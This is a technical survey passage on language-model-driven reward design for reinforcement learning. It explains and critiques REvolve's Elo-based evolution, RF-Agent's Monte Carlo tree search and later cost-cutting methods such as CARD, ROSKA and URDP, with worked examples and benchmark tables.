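Work on materials search suggests that dividing the population helps, but that REvolve's 13 groups may be too many for its budget. *LLEMA* (2025), which uses language models to search for new materials, compared one, five and ten sub-populations with a fixed total of 250 iterations. A single population did worst on all four tasks. Five sub-populations did best on three tasks and nearly matched ten on the fourth. With ten, each sub-population had about 25 iterations, which the paper describes as too few for refinement. REvolve's groups get about a third as many.

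Other systems give conflicting results on how many populations to use. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), which searches for useful input variables for prediction models, merging the populations into one hurt performance more than any other change tested. In *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which tries to make machine-learning code run faster, the evolutionary system improved when it used one population instead of three and concentrated on mutating its best programs. *AdaEvolve* (2026) found that two fixed sub-populations worked better than five for packing circles into a space, while five worked better than two for a signal-processing task, although the second difference was small relative to the variation between runs.

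REvolve's choice of parents may matter as much as the number of groups. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied how often its system chose parents from different sub-populations. Performance rose steadily as this share increased from zero to a half, the highest value tested. REvolve always takes both parents from the same group, so a good steering component in one group can't be combined with a good speed component in another until one of them migrates. These results are only a rough guide to what would suit REvolve, because none of these systems designs rewards and most can test a candidate in far less time than the 50 hours it takes to train a policy.

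### From video comparisons to ratings

In each generation, ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds. For each pair, they choose the driving they prefer or declare a tie, and they tick boxes to mark aspects that were satisfactory or need improvement. The ticked boxes go into GPT-4's prompt as comments, like those about smooth steering in the mutation example. Using checkboxes keeps the comments consistent, but the researchers still had to decide in advance which aspects of driving to list.

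REvolve turns the preferences into fitness scores with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A in a comparison is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

After the comparison, the system adds K × (S_A − E_A) to A's rating, where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one result can move a rating, and REvolve uses 32. When two policies rated 1500 are compared, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484.

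The same formula translates a gap in ratings into a preference rate. In the published driving results, REvolve's best policy has a rating of 1575 and Eureka's has 1499. The gap of 76 points gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−76 / 400)) ≈ 0.61,

so evaluators should prefer REvolve's driving about 61% of the time, counting a tie as half. That is a noticeable preference, but people would still choose Eureka's driving in roughly two comparisons out of five.

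Each generation's ratings are rough because they come from few comparisons. Ten evaluators judge 20 pairs each, for a total of 200 comparisons. If these involve only the 16 new policies, each policy appears in 25. An exactly average policy would win 12 or 13 of these, give or take two or three by luck, so its win rate could easily be 40% or 60%. A change from 50% to 60% corresponds to about 70 Elo points, nearly the whole gap between REvolve and Eureka. During the search, a chance error that large can affect whether a new reward gets into its sub-population.

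The order of the comparisons also affects the ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and win one comparison each. If A wins first, B gets slightly more than A's 16 points for its later win, because it is by then rated lower, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Elo Uncovered*, using simulated comparisons of language models. Across 1,000 comparisons, the ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When the two models were nearly equal, a single ordering often gave unstable ratings, and a higher K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orderings of the same results largely solved the problem, and REvolve could do this without asking its evaluators for more judgements.

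Elo ratings are also relative, so a rating of 1550 in one group of policies doesn't mean the same as 1550 in another. The admission rule can compare new rewards fairly with old ones only if human evaluators have compared their policies, either directly or through shared opponents. Including older policies would leave fewer comparisons for each new one.

Later systems have tried other ways to get preference labels. *R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also evolves the structure of the reward, but it gets its labels from a set of critics that vote on which stretches of behaviour are better. It then uses the labels with high agreement to tune the numbers in the reward code.

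### Driving results

The driving task takes place in AirSim, a realistic simulator. The car has to drive through a city for 1,000 steps without crashing or breaking the speed limits, using a camera view and sensor readings. The prompts omit the simulator's name and use new variable names so that GPT-4 can't simply recall an existing AirSim reward.

Hazra and colleagues compared four searches. REvolve and Eureka both used human ratings and comments, while REvolve Auto and Eureka Auto used the written fitness function and the statistics on reward components. Three people also drove the simulated car ten times each with a steering wheel and pedals. The June 2024 version reports these results:

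| Driver | Written fitness | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 0.90 | 1595 |
| REvolve | 0.84 | 1534 |
| REvolve Auto | 0.81 | 1518 |
| Eureka | 0.72 | 1453 |
| Eureka Auto | 0.70 | 1401 |
| Expert-designed reward | 0.65 | not rated |

The design separates the effect of the search from the effect of human judgement. Changing from greedy to evolutionary search raised the written fitness by 0.12 with human feedback and by 0.11 without it. Adding human feedback raised it by only 0.03 for REvolve and 0.02 for Eureka. The Elo ratings show the same pattern, and because they come from people, they may be less likely than a written measure to undervalue human feedback. The change of search raised the ratings by 81 points with human feedback and 117 without it, while human feedback raised them by 16 for REvolve and 52 for Eureka. By the Elo formula, a 16-point gap means evaluators would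 prefer REvolve to its automatic version only about 52% of the time.

In these results, the first objection to Eureka matters more than the second. Most of the improvement came from the search, and REvolve would have kept nearly all of it if a short written measure had replaced human judgement.

On the project's website, Hazra and colleagues report that REvolve's policy had no collisions, and that it steered more smoothly, followed its lane better and handled turns at intersections better than Eureka's. New policies trained with REvolve's reward in two unfamiliar driving scenes also outperformed those trained with the expert's reward.

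### A humanoid, a hand and two random seeds

The published version tests REvolve on two more tasks. In one, a simulated humanoid has to run fast and in a human-like way. In the other, a simulated robot hand has to turn a door handle and open the door within 400 steps. The best rewards for the humanoid gave an average speed of 5.67 with human feedback and 4.71 with the automatic version. For the hand, the fitness scores were 0.81 and 0.64, respectively.

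Human feedback seems to help much more here than it did in driving. The humanoid result is surprising because the task description defines success by speed, yet the search guided by people, who could also reward a natural-looking run, produced the faster policy. The evaluators' comments may have given GPT-4 information that the statistics lacked. REvolve's prompts include both, so the human version has more information as well as different judges.

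Luck could also explain a good part of these differences. Because training is so resource-intensive, the June 2024 experiments used one random seed, or a single run of each search, and the published version used two. Two runs provide very little information about how much a search's results vary. A standard 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average with two runs, compared with 2.8 with five. Comparing only one or two runs also removes most of the protection that Eureka gets from its five restarts. The evidence that evolutionary search beats greedy search therefore rests more on the advantage appearing both with and without human feedback than on its size.

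### What the winning rewards pay for

Hazra and colleagues point out that people can read and correct REvolve's rewards, unlike a reward hidden inside a neural network. Reading the winning rewards is worthwhile because two of them have faults that the search did not remove.

The best driving reward has components for speed, staying near the centre of the road and smooth steering, and it caps the total at 1. In the target range of 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, the speed component alone is at least 1.5, so steering smoothly and staying near the centre can add to the reward only outside that range. If REvolve's policy does steer more smoothly than Eureka's, that may be because the evaluators picked a policy that happened to be smooth. In that case, training again with the same reward might not reproduce the smoothness.

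In the best reward for the hand, one component has the wrong sign. It is −exp(−distance / 10), where distance is measured from the palm to the door handle. Its value is −1 per step when the palm is at the handle and about −0.95 when the palm is half a metre away, so the agent loses a little reward by approaching the handle it needs to turn. A comment in the code suggests that a mutation introduced this formula. The error probably did little harm, because the same reward adds a bonus of 100 for opening the door.

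## How does RF-Agent use tree search to design rewards?

RF-Agent keeps every reward function it has tried and uses a formula to decide which one to develop next. Gao and colleagues at Beihang University presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. They argue that greedy and evolutionary searches make poor use of past results and don't balance improving the best reward so far with exploring less-tested alternatives. RF-Agent instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became famous through its use in board games.

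### Monte Carlo tree search

A program that plays Go can't follow every possible line of play to the end, so it samples some of them. It builds a tree in which the root is the current position and each branch is a move, and it repeats four stages:

1. **Selection:** The program starts at the root and picks one child at each level until it reaches a leaf, a position that it has not yet developed.
2. **Expansion:** It adds one or more positions that could come next.
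3. **Simulation:** It plays the game out from there, often with random moves, to see who wins.
4. **Backup:** It adds the result to the record of every position on the path back to the root.

After many repetitions, the strong moves tend to have high win rates. But a program that always picks the move with the highest win rate may abandon a good move because it lost its first two trial games, and trying all moves equally wastes most of the program's time on bad ones. A 2006 formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) addresses both problems by adding a bonus to each move's win rate. The bonus is large for moves with few trials and shrinks as the trials add up.

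Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*, applied the method to programs that language models wrote as rules of thumb for problems such as finding a short route through 50 cities. Their system already had most of RF-Agent's components. It could test 1,000 programs per search because each test took at most a minute, whereas RF-Agent has to train a policy to test each reward.

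### A tree of rewards

Each node in RF-Agent's tree holds a design thought (a short description of the idea behind the reward), the reward code, the fitness of the trained policy, and a reward reflection like Eureka's. The root is empty, and its children are the first drafts. When RF-Agent develops a node, the language model writes new rewards based on it, and these become the node's children.

RF-Agent trains a policy where a Go program would play out a game. A Go program can play thousands of games through the same position, and each one improves its estimate of that position. RF-Agent trains only one policy per reward during the search, so a high visit count means it has explored a branch heavily, but doesn't make the score of any reward in that branch more accurate. If a policy scores well by luck, nothing in the tree directly corrects that score.

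### Choosing a node to develop

RF-Agent starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest selection score, then repeats this until it reaches a node without children. The score is

(Q(child) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ × [√(2 ln(N(parent) + 1) / N(child)) + σ(v(child))].

Q is a node's value, which starts as its fitness and later also reflects its descendants. The formula uses Q_min and Q_max to scale all values from 0 to 1, so it works for tasks with different fitness measures. N is the number of visits, and the square root is the bonus for rarely visited nodes. v is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is, which a function σ converts to a positive number. The exploration weight λ sets how much the bonus and the estimate count.

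In this invented example of the effect of λ, a smaller version of RF-Agent adds four children at a time. It has developed node A once, which gives A four visits, but has not yet developed A's siblings B and C, which have one visit each. Their parent therefore has six visits. Values in the tree range from 0 to 0.8. The table omits the language model's estimates because they are equal for all three nodes.

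| Child | Value | Visits | Scaled value | Bonus | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.49 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.97 | 2.35 | 1.36 |
| C | 0.0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

With a weight of 1, RF-Agent would develop B, even though A has a much higher value. With a weight of 0.5, it would go back to A and choose among A's children. A and B tie at a weight of about 0.63.

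In the real system, λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero over the search, so RF-Agent would stay with A in this example from the start. The first choice would be close, though, because RF-Agent adds eight children at a time, which would give A eight visits and lower the break-even weight to about 0.44. By the end of the search, the bonus is gone and RF-Agent follows the highest values down the tree.

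### Estimating promise from the code

On hard tasks, the first rewards often produce policies with fitness at or near zero, so fitness gives little basis for choosing which reward to develop. In the cabinet task, for example, a reward that teaches the arm to grasp the handle but not open the drawer can score the same as one that teaches it nothing.

RF-Agent therefore also asks the language model for an estimate, which Gao and colleagues call a self-verify score. The model describes how an expert policy would move to carry out the task, then rates how well the reward fits that description on a scale from −1 to 1. The prompt includes the design thought and the code but not the training results, so the estimate adds information that the fitness doesn't provide.

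The estimate has a small effect on selection, though. The function σ is a softmax, which turns a set of ratings into positive shares that add up to 1. If one of eight siblings is rated 0.8 and the others 0.5, its share is 0.16 and each of theirs is 0.12, and multiplying by 0.4 reduces the difference to less than 0.02. Even if one sibling gets the top rating and the other seven get the lowest, the difference is only about 0.18, while the scaled value can differ by as much as 1.

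So the estimate mostly breaks ties, and the scaling makes it less useful when success rates are low, which is when it is meant to help. If the best success rate so far is 2% and the worst is zero, the reward function that reached 2% gets a scaled value of 1, so a few lucky episodes can outweigh any estimate. RF-Agent also gets the estimate only after it has trained the policy, so a low rating can't be used to skip a training run.

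### Five ways to write a child

RF-Agent gives the language model five kinds of instruction, or actions, for developing a node. Each expansion produces eight children:

- Two children change the **structure** of the parent's reward, for example by adding or removing a component.
- Two change the **weights** and other numbers in it.
- Two come from **crossover**, which combines the parent with components of high-scoring rewards from anywhere in the tree.
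- One comes from **path reasoning**. The model sees the parent and some of its ancestors in order, works out which changes helped, and writes a reward that builds on them.
- One is a deliberately **different design**. The model sees the parent along with random nodes from other branches and has to write something with a different form.

The first two actions use only the parent, and the others bring in information from elsewhere in the tree. Crossover is less restricted than in REvolve, where both parents must come from the same sub-population. The mix of actions also counters a common weakness of these searches. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes the diminishing returns of later rounds to language models mostly adjusting coefficients instead of changing a reward's structure. RF-Agent asks the model to adjust coefficients for only two of every eight children.

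Gao and colleagues show the results of applying all five actions to one parent node, from a task in which two side-by-side robot hands pass an object between them. The parent's reward has five components. Three reward bringing the object near the goal, getting it within 0.1 of the goal and keeping the hands near the object. The other two are a penalty when one hand is nearer to the object than the other and a small penalty on the distance between the hands.

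| Action | Main changes in the child |
|---|---|
| Structure | Turned the penalty on the distance between the hands into a bonus of up to 1 for holding them close together |
| Weights | Doubled the success bonus but required the object to be within 0.05 of the goal; halved the penalty for uneven hands |
| Crossover | Doubled the success bonus; added a new term that pays for keeping the hands close together |
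| Path reasoning | Left at least four of the five components mathematically unchanged |
| Different design | Replaced the gradual terms with fixed payments for reaching the object and the goal, plus a term based on the object's speed |

Here, path reasoning produced a reward function almost identical to its parent, so RF-Agent used a full training run to test nearly the same reward again. If the new version happens to score higher, the search will treat it as an improvement.

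The design meant to be different does differ, but its speed term does the opposite of what its name suggests. The code calls the term a smoothness reward and computes it as −exp(−0.2 × speed). This is −1 when the object is still and rises towards 0 as the object speeds up, so it rewards fast movement. That might help in a task where one hand has to pass an object to the other, but not for the stated reason.

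### Thought alignment

The language model writes each design thought before the code, on the theory that planning first leads to better code. But the model may not implement what it described. If the code crashes, RF-Agent sends the error message back to the model, whose correction may change the reward so that it no longer matches the design thought. Later prompts include the design thoughts, so an inaccurate one could mislead the next revision.

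RF-Agent therefore has the model describe the reward again once the code runs. It gives the model the original thought and the working code and asks for a summary, in fewer than four sentences, of the reward's components and how they fit together. Gao and colleagues call this thought alignment.

The paper's own example shows that it can miss errors. For the parent node in the hand-passing task, the new description is more complete than the old one, but it wrongly mentions "a smoothness penalty to promote fluid motion". The similarly named variable in the code measures the distance between the two hands, not how smoothly they move. The model seems to have based this part of the description on the variable's name.

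### Passing results back up the tree

After training the eight new policies, RF-Agent updates every node on the path back to the root:

Q(node) ← (1 − η) × Q(node) + η × (highest Q among its children)

N(node) ← sum of its children's visits

A weak reward gets credit for leading to a good one. The update rate η is 0.7, so if a reward with a fitness of 0.2 has a child that scores 0.6, the reward's value rises to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. Its parent's value then rises by a smaller amount.

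The rule uses the best child because a reward search only needs to find one good result. A game-playing program averages the results instead, because it has to allow for everything that might follow a move. The rule can also lower a reward's value. If a reward scores 0.6 but its best child scores only 0.2, its value falls to 0.32, and the search becomes more likely to try another branch.

### A cup that two hands must turn

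Gao and colleagues trace one successful path through the tree for a task in which two robot hands must grasp a cup by its two handles and turn it. An attempt succeeds if the cup ends up within about 45 degrees of the target orientation.

1. Early in the search, a structural change added a component that pays for bringing the hands close to the handles.
2. RF-Agent returned to this reward later and combined it with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree. The child had new weights and a component to keep the cup's rotation steady.
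3. Path reasoning then produced a reward with one more component, which steadies the cup's movement through space. Its policy performed very well.

The order makes sense because the hands have to reach the handles before it matters how steadily they turn the cup. A greedy search could have made the same three changes only if each of these rewards had scored highest in its round.

The paper also shows the paths to the best rewards on two other two-handed tasks. Both paths include actions that draw on other parts of the tree, and Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that information from those parts is important. The evidence is weak because half of all children come from such actions, so a path with four revisions would include at least one of them about 94% of the time by chance.

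### How large does the tree get?

Gao and colleagues allowed 80 candidates per search on IsaacGym tasks and 512 on two-handed tasks. Each expansion adds eight children, so a search has about ten expansions on IsaacGym tasks and 64 on two-handed tasks. In a tree of 80 rewards, about 70 therefore never become parents. The search uses the selection formula only around ten times to choose which node to develop, while a search in a game might use it thousands of times.

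Selection also always continues down to a node without children, so in the published pseudocode RF-Agent never adds a ninth child to a node and never writes new first drafts. If all the first drafts share a flaw, the search has to fix it through revisions, especially the different designs. Zheng and colleagues let their system add children to nodes that already had some. Without this feature, their average route through 50 cities was 12.1% longer than the best possible one, up from 10.7%.

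The tree keeps every reward, but later prompts to the language model include only some of them. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) logged a run of this kind of tree search with 128 candidates on a door-closing task. They found that 79% of the candidates never appeared in a later prompt, so most of the information from failed rewards went unused. This is still a clear improvement on Eureka, which would reuse only seven of 128 candidates, or about 5%.

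### Results on 17 tasks

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and the automatic version of REvolve, giving all three the same number of candidate rewards. They tested the methods on seven IsaacGym tasks, using GPT-4o-mini and then the stronger GPT-4o to write the rewards. Each number in the table is an average over five policies trained with the final reward. Higher scores are better, including on the two tasks with negative scores.

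| Task | Human reward | Eureka, 4o-mini | REvolve, 4o-mini | RF-Agent, 4o-mini | Eureka, 4o | REvolve, 4o | RF-Agent, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running speed) | 6.75 | 4.87 | 5.16 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 5.90 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid (running speed) | 5.89 | 3.29 | 3.12 | 5.91 | 5.44 | 4.87 | 6.37 |
| Four-legged robot (velocity error) | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.80 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
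| Quadcopter (distance from target) | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Allegro Hand (successes in a row) | 11.41 | 13.87 | 18.40 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 23.11 | 24.04 |
| Shadow Hand (successes in a row) | 8.56 | 10.81 | 10.61 | 13.13 | 12.27 | 9.02 | 14.09 |
| Cabinet (success rate) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

RF-Agent has the best score or ties for it on every task with both models. With GPT-4o it beats the human reward on all seven tasks, and with GPT-4o-mini on all but the ant task.

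RF-Agent's lead is much more convincing with the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o, all three methods reach the same score on the four-legged robot, Eureka ties with RF-Agent on the quadcopter, and the gap on the Allegro Hand is smaller than the standard deviation of RF-Agent's score. The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of search method. Eureka with GPT-4o beats RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini on two tasks, loses on three and ties on two.

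These averages, like the original Eureka results, don't show how much the search itself varies, so RF-Agent's consistency across tasks is stronger evidence for it than the size of any one gap.

For the ten two-handed tasks, the researchers raised the limit to 512 candidates and used only GPT-4o-mini. They divided the tasks by how well the human rewards worked. The methods differed most on tasks where the human rewards did well, such as putting an object in a bucket, stacking blocks and unscrewing a bottle cap. On those three, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the success rate of the human rewards, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human rewards. All three methods did well on the tasks where the human rewards did poorly, which involved larger objects such as doors and kettles, and RF-Agent did best on most of them.

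A later rerun contradicts the result on those three tasks. *Beyond Scripted Search* gave each method 128 candidates and used a newer model, MiniMax-M2.7:

| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object into bucket | 53% | 37% |
| Block stacking | 53% | 17% |
| Bottle cap | 87% | 84% |

The smaller budget leaves RF-Agent with about 16 expansions instead of 64, which may have hurt its performance. The stronger model may also have helped Eureka more than RF-Agent, as GPT-4o seems to have done on IsaacGym. The original comparison may also have put Eureka at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues kept its 16 candidates per round, so 512 candidates would make 32 rounds if run as a single search, without the restarts Ma and colleagues used.

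RF-Agent's longer prompts cost little compared with training. On the ant task, the language model calls for a search cost 32 cents with RF-Agent, 18 cents with Eureka and 20 cents with REvolve. An RF-Agent search on four consumer graphics cards took about 9 hours for an IsaacGym task and 40 hours for a two-handed task.

### Is it the tree or the prompts?

RF-Agent differs from Eureka in its selection rule, its five actions and its design thoughts, any of which could explain its lead. Gao and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system, mostly on three IsaacGym tasks (the ant, the cabinet and the Allegro Hand) with GPT-4o-mini. They reported more detailed results for two of these tasks, which the table shows alongside the scores of the two rival methods.

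| Version | Ant | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Full RF-Agent | 6.22 | 22.52 |
| No deliberately different designs | 6.08 | 22.19 |
| Only structure, weights and path reasoning | 5.94 | 21.26 |
| Only structure, weights and crossover | 5.77 | 21.90 |
| Only structure and weights | 5.13 | 18.76 |
| Only crossover and path reasoning | 4.85 | 19.21 |
| No thought alignment | 5.94 | 18.55 |
| No design thought before the code | 5.08 | 18.07 |
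| Neither | 4.96 | 14.64 |
| REvolve | 5.16 | 18.40 |
| Eureka | 4.87 | 13.87 |

Without design thoughts and thought alignment, RF-Agent does barely better than Eureka on either task, even with its tree and all five actions. When limited to the two actions that use only the parent, it does about as well as REvolve. On these tasks, most of RF-Agent's lead therefore depends on what the language model reads and writes at each step. Asking a model to describe its idea before coding is easy to add to any other method, and the two best recipes in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* take this step from RF-Agent.

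The smaller differences in the table may be noise. The full system's score on the ant has a standard deviation of 0.90 across the five policies, so the drop of 0.14 without the different designs is very weak evidence that those designs help. Crossover and path reasoning seem to be partial substitutes, because adding either one to the two basic actions recovers most of the loss.

Gao and colleagues tested the tree most directly by changing how RF-Agent selects nodes while keeping the actions and design thoughts the same. They tried greedy selection, depth-first search (which keeps following one branch downwards) and breadth-first search (which develops every node on one level before moving to the next). Each alternative performed much worse on at least one of the three tasks, which suggests that the selection formula helps, but perhaps not on every task.

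The RF-Agent paper also reports that the self-verify score helps. This is a little surprising, since it can change the selection score only slightly, and ruling out luck would require repeating the searches. Each search has only about ten expansions, so breaking a single tie differently at the start can send the whole search down another branch.

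## How have later methods cut the cost or widened the search?

Training policies takes up nearly all the computing time in reward search. REvolve's 112 driving policies add up to about 5,600 hours of training. Even if all 16 policies in a generation train at the same time, seven generations take about two weeks. Hazra and colleagues point out that the evolutionary method needs no more computing than Eureka, so it isn't the reason training takes so long. Tree search doesn't reduce the training either, because RF-Agent trains a policy for every reward in its tree.

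### Rejecting rewards before training

CARD, a system from 2025, tries to avoid training policies on bad rewards. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD stores recordings of earlier policies and checks whether a new reward ranks the successes above the failures. If it doesn't, the language model can revise the reward without a training run.

Here is how the check could work on the button-pressing arm, in an invented example with episodes of up to six steps. The arm starts 10 cm from the button. In one recording it moves to 5 cm and then presses the button, which ends the episode. In the other it moves to 5 cm, then to 1 cm, and hovers there for the rest of the episode. The check adds up what each recording would have earned under two candidate rewards:

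| Candidate reward | Press at step 2 | Hover for 6 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, plus 1 for pressing | 2.5 | 5.0 | Rejected |
| Increase in closeness, minus 0.1 per step, plus 1 for pressing | 1.8 | 0.3 | Goes on to training |

This takes a fraction of a second and catches the hovering problem before any training.

A reward function can pass the check and still be bad. If the first candidate gave 10 for pressing instead of 1, the successful recording would score 11.5 and the candidate would pass. But an arm that hovered and pressed only on the last step would score 15.1, and the check can't detect this because none of the recordings include that behavior. A sparse reward function that gives a reward only for pressing would always pass, although an untrained arm learns very little from it. The check also needs at least one recorded success, which may take a long time to get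 on a hard task.

CARD's developers report that it beat other methods on two sets of robot manipulation tasks, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested it independently and found no consistent advantage.

### Starting from a trained policy

Eureka trains every policy from scratch, so a humanoid has to relearn how to stand under each new reward. ROSKA, introduced in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by building on the best policy so far. It uses GPT-4o to write the rewards.

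Copying the old policy exactly can backfire, because a network that has fully adapted to one reward may be slow to learn from another. ROSKA therefore blends the old policy with a random one:

θ_start = α × θ_best + (1 − α) × θ_random

Here θ is the set of numbers inside the policy's neural network. An α of 1 copies the old policy, and an α of 0 starts from scratch. For each new reward, ROSKA tries 12 values of α in short training runs of 200 epochs, or training cycles. The first six values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and ROSKA chooses the other six by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results. The best blend trains for another 300 epochs, and then only the best of the six policies in a round trains for 2,500 more.

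This schedule takes 80,300 epochs over five rounds, compared with 90,000 if each of the 30 rewards had its own 3,000-epoch run. This matches the paper's statement that ROSKA uses 89% as much training data as Eureka. The reduction is small because ROSKA spends more than 70% of its epochs testing blends.

ROSKA beat Eureka on all six IsaacGym tasks that Huang and colleagues tried, with a human-normalised score 95.3% higher on average. On the Shadow Hand task, it reached 24.3 successes in a row, compared with 9.6 for Eureka, and the success rate on the cabinet task rose from 31% to 85%. A version limited to 56% of Eureka's training data did about as well as Eureka on the ant and the humanoid and better on the Shadow Hand. The result with less data is stronger evidence that ROSKA saves computing.

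However, ROSKA's score measures something different from Eureka's. If every round brings an improvement, the final ROSKA policy has trained for 15,000 epochs under five rewards, although each blend erases some of what it learned. A Eureka policy learns everything from one reward in a single run. ROSKA's results therefore don't show that its last reward could train a new policy from scratch, which matters only if the goal is a reusable reward rather than one working policy.

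Much of the gain seems to come from the extra training. On the Shadow Hand, copying the old policy without blending scored 21.6, achieving about 80% of the full method's improvement over Eureka. Blending was more important on the humanoid, where copying without blending averaged 6.2, compared with 7.2 for training from scratch and 9.1 for the full method.

### Sharing experience

LaRes, another system from 2025, shares experience between rewards instead of passing on a policy. Agents training under different rewards add their experience to one pool, so if one robot arm happens to hit the button, the others can learn from that too. This is possible because a reward function is code, so the system can calculate the reward for any recorded movement under any of the functions.

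Policies can share data only if the learning algorithm can use old data from other policies. Eureka uses PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour, so Eureka can't make this saving with PPO.

### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

Language models can propose useful reward components but are worse at choosing the numbers in them. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where Eureka's performance got worse during a search and found that in 75% of them the model had changed only the numbers. On the humanoid task, the model kept switching between the same few settings.

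Their system, URDP, divides the work. A language model (DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiments) writes the components, and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. The second part resembles the weight search by Faust and colleagues, except that people no longer have to write the terms. Each round has five steps:

1. The language model writes several rewards for the task.
2. URDP gives each component an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the share of the rewards that contain a nearly identical component.
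3. It discards rewards that have the same components as another reward.
4. For each remaining reward, the optimiser tries different weights and trains a policy with each setting. Rewards with higher uncertainty get more tries.
5. The language model sees the results and revises the components.

Suppose 12 of 16 rewards contain the same closeness term and only one has a term for smooth movement. The closeness term's uncertainty is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25, and the smoothness term's is 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94. If the limit is 20 tries, a reward with an overall uncertainty of 0.25 gets five.

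The reasoning is that a language model tends to give consistent answers on tasks it handles well, so a component that keeps appearing probably needs less testing. But a model can also repeat a mistake. GPT-4 wrote a spin penalty that fades at high speeds in both Eureka examples described earlier, and URDP would treat a common error like this as a safe choice. Removing duplicates is less risky because it only avoids testing the same idea twice.

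The table compares URDP with Eureka on 35 tasks. It lists the average number of training runs each method needed to reach its best result. The scores come from a separate comparison in which both methods had the same number of runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs, Eureka | Runs, URDP | Score, Eureka | Score, URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym (human-normalised score) | 9 | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
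| Two-handed tasks (success rate) | 20 | 80.1 | 57.8 | 47% | 68% |
| ManiSkill2 (success rate) | 6 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 45% | 79% |

Yang and colleagues report that URDP needs 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka. This figure weights the three benchmarks equally, although one has 20 tasks and another has six. Weighting every task equally gives about 61%. They also report a 132% improvement in the IsaacGym score, but the scores in their table give 113%. The gains are large by either calculation, and they support dividing the work between the language model and the optimiser. Results got worse when the language model set the weights instead of the optimiser. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, combines very similar ideas and also reports using fewer resources.

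The run counts may overstate what a user would save, because nobody can tell during a search whether it has reached its best result. The conclusion of *R²E* lists when to stop as an open problem.

R*, the evolutionary system by Li and colleagues, sets the numbers without training a policy for each setting. It adjusts them until the reward agrees with its critics, which are functions written by the language model that vote on which of two stretches of behaviour is better. The usual formula for this kind of preference learning is

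P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A))),

where G is the total reward for a stretch of behaviour.

In the button example, the first candidate gave 2.5 to the recording with a press and 5.0 to the one without. The formula gives the recording with the press only an 8% chance of being better. Raising the bonus for pressing from 1 to 10 increases this to more than 99%. An optimiser can find a change like this from recordings alone, whereas URDP has to train a policy to test it. However, R* has to rely on the critics' labels instead of the actual fitness that URDP uses.

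Changing the weights also can't add a missing component, such as a penalty for delay. R* changes the structure of reward functions by having the language model alter them and by swapping whole components between them. Swapping needs no call to the language model, but these calls are so cheap that skipping them saves little.

### Designing what the agent observes

Some researchers have the language model design more than the reward. DrEureka also uses it to choose how much the simulator's physics should vary during training. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, have it design what the agent observes, because a good reward is of little use if the agent can't observe the information it needs.

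In the LIMEN system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes both the reward function and an observation function, which turns the simulator's raw state into the list of numbers that the policy receives. In one task, an agent on a grid has to put one object next to another. By default, it receives only a list of what is on the nearby squares. A better observation function can give it the direction and distance to each object.

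LIMEN sorts its candidates by observation list length and reward code complexity so that the search keeps different kinds of design. Each search tests 30 candidates, one after another, and trains up to three policies for each. On the grid tasks, a short training run first removes candidates that almost never succeed. A search takes one to three hours on a GPU for a grid task and six or seven for a robot task, and the language model costs between $3 and $11.

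Jaswal and colleagues compared the full system, which changes both the reward and the observations, with versions that change only one of them. On the object-placing task, the full system reached 99% and the reward-only version 19%. On a harder task with several rooms, the figures were 85% and 1%. A robot arm that had to follow a moving target needed a better reward. Changing only the observations gave 0%, only the reward 70%, and both 45%.

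A wider search can also do worse. It has many more combinations to explore with the same 30 candidates, and the language model tends to write needlessly long observation lists, including one of 174 numbers for the easiest grid task. The arm result also shows why retraining the winner is important. The best design scored 67% during the search, when each candidate had only three policies, but 45% when Jaswal and colleagues trained ten new ones.

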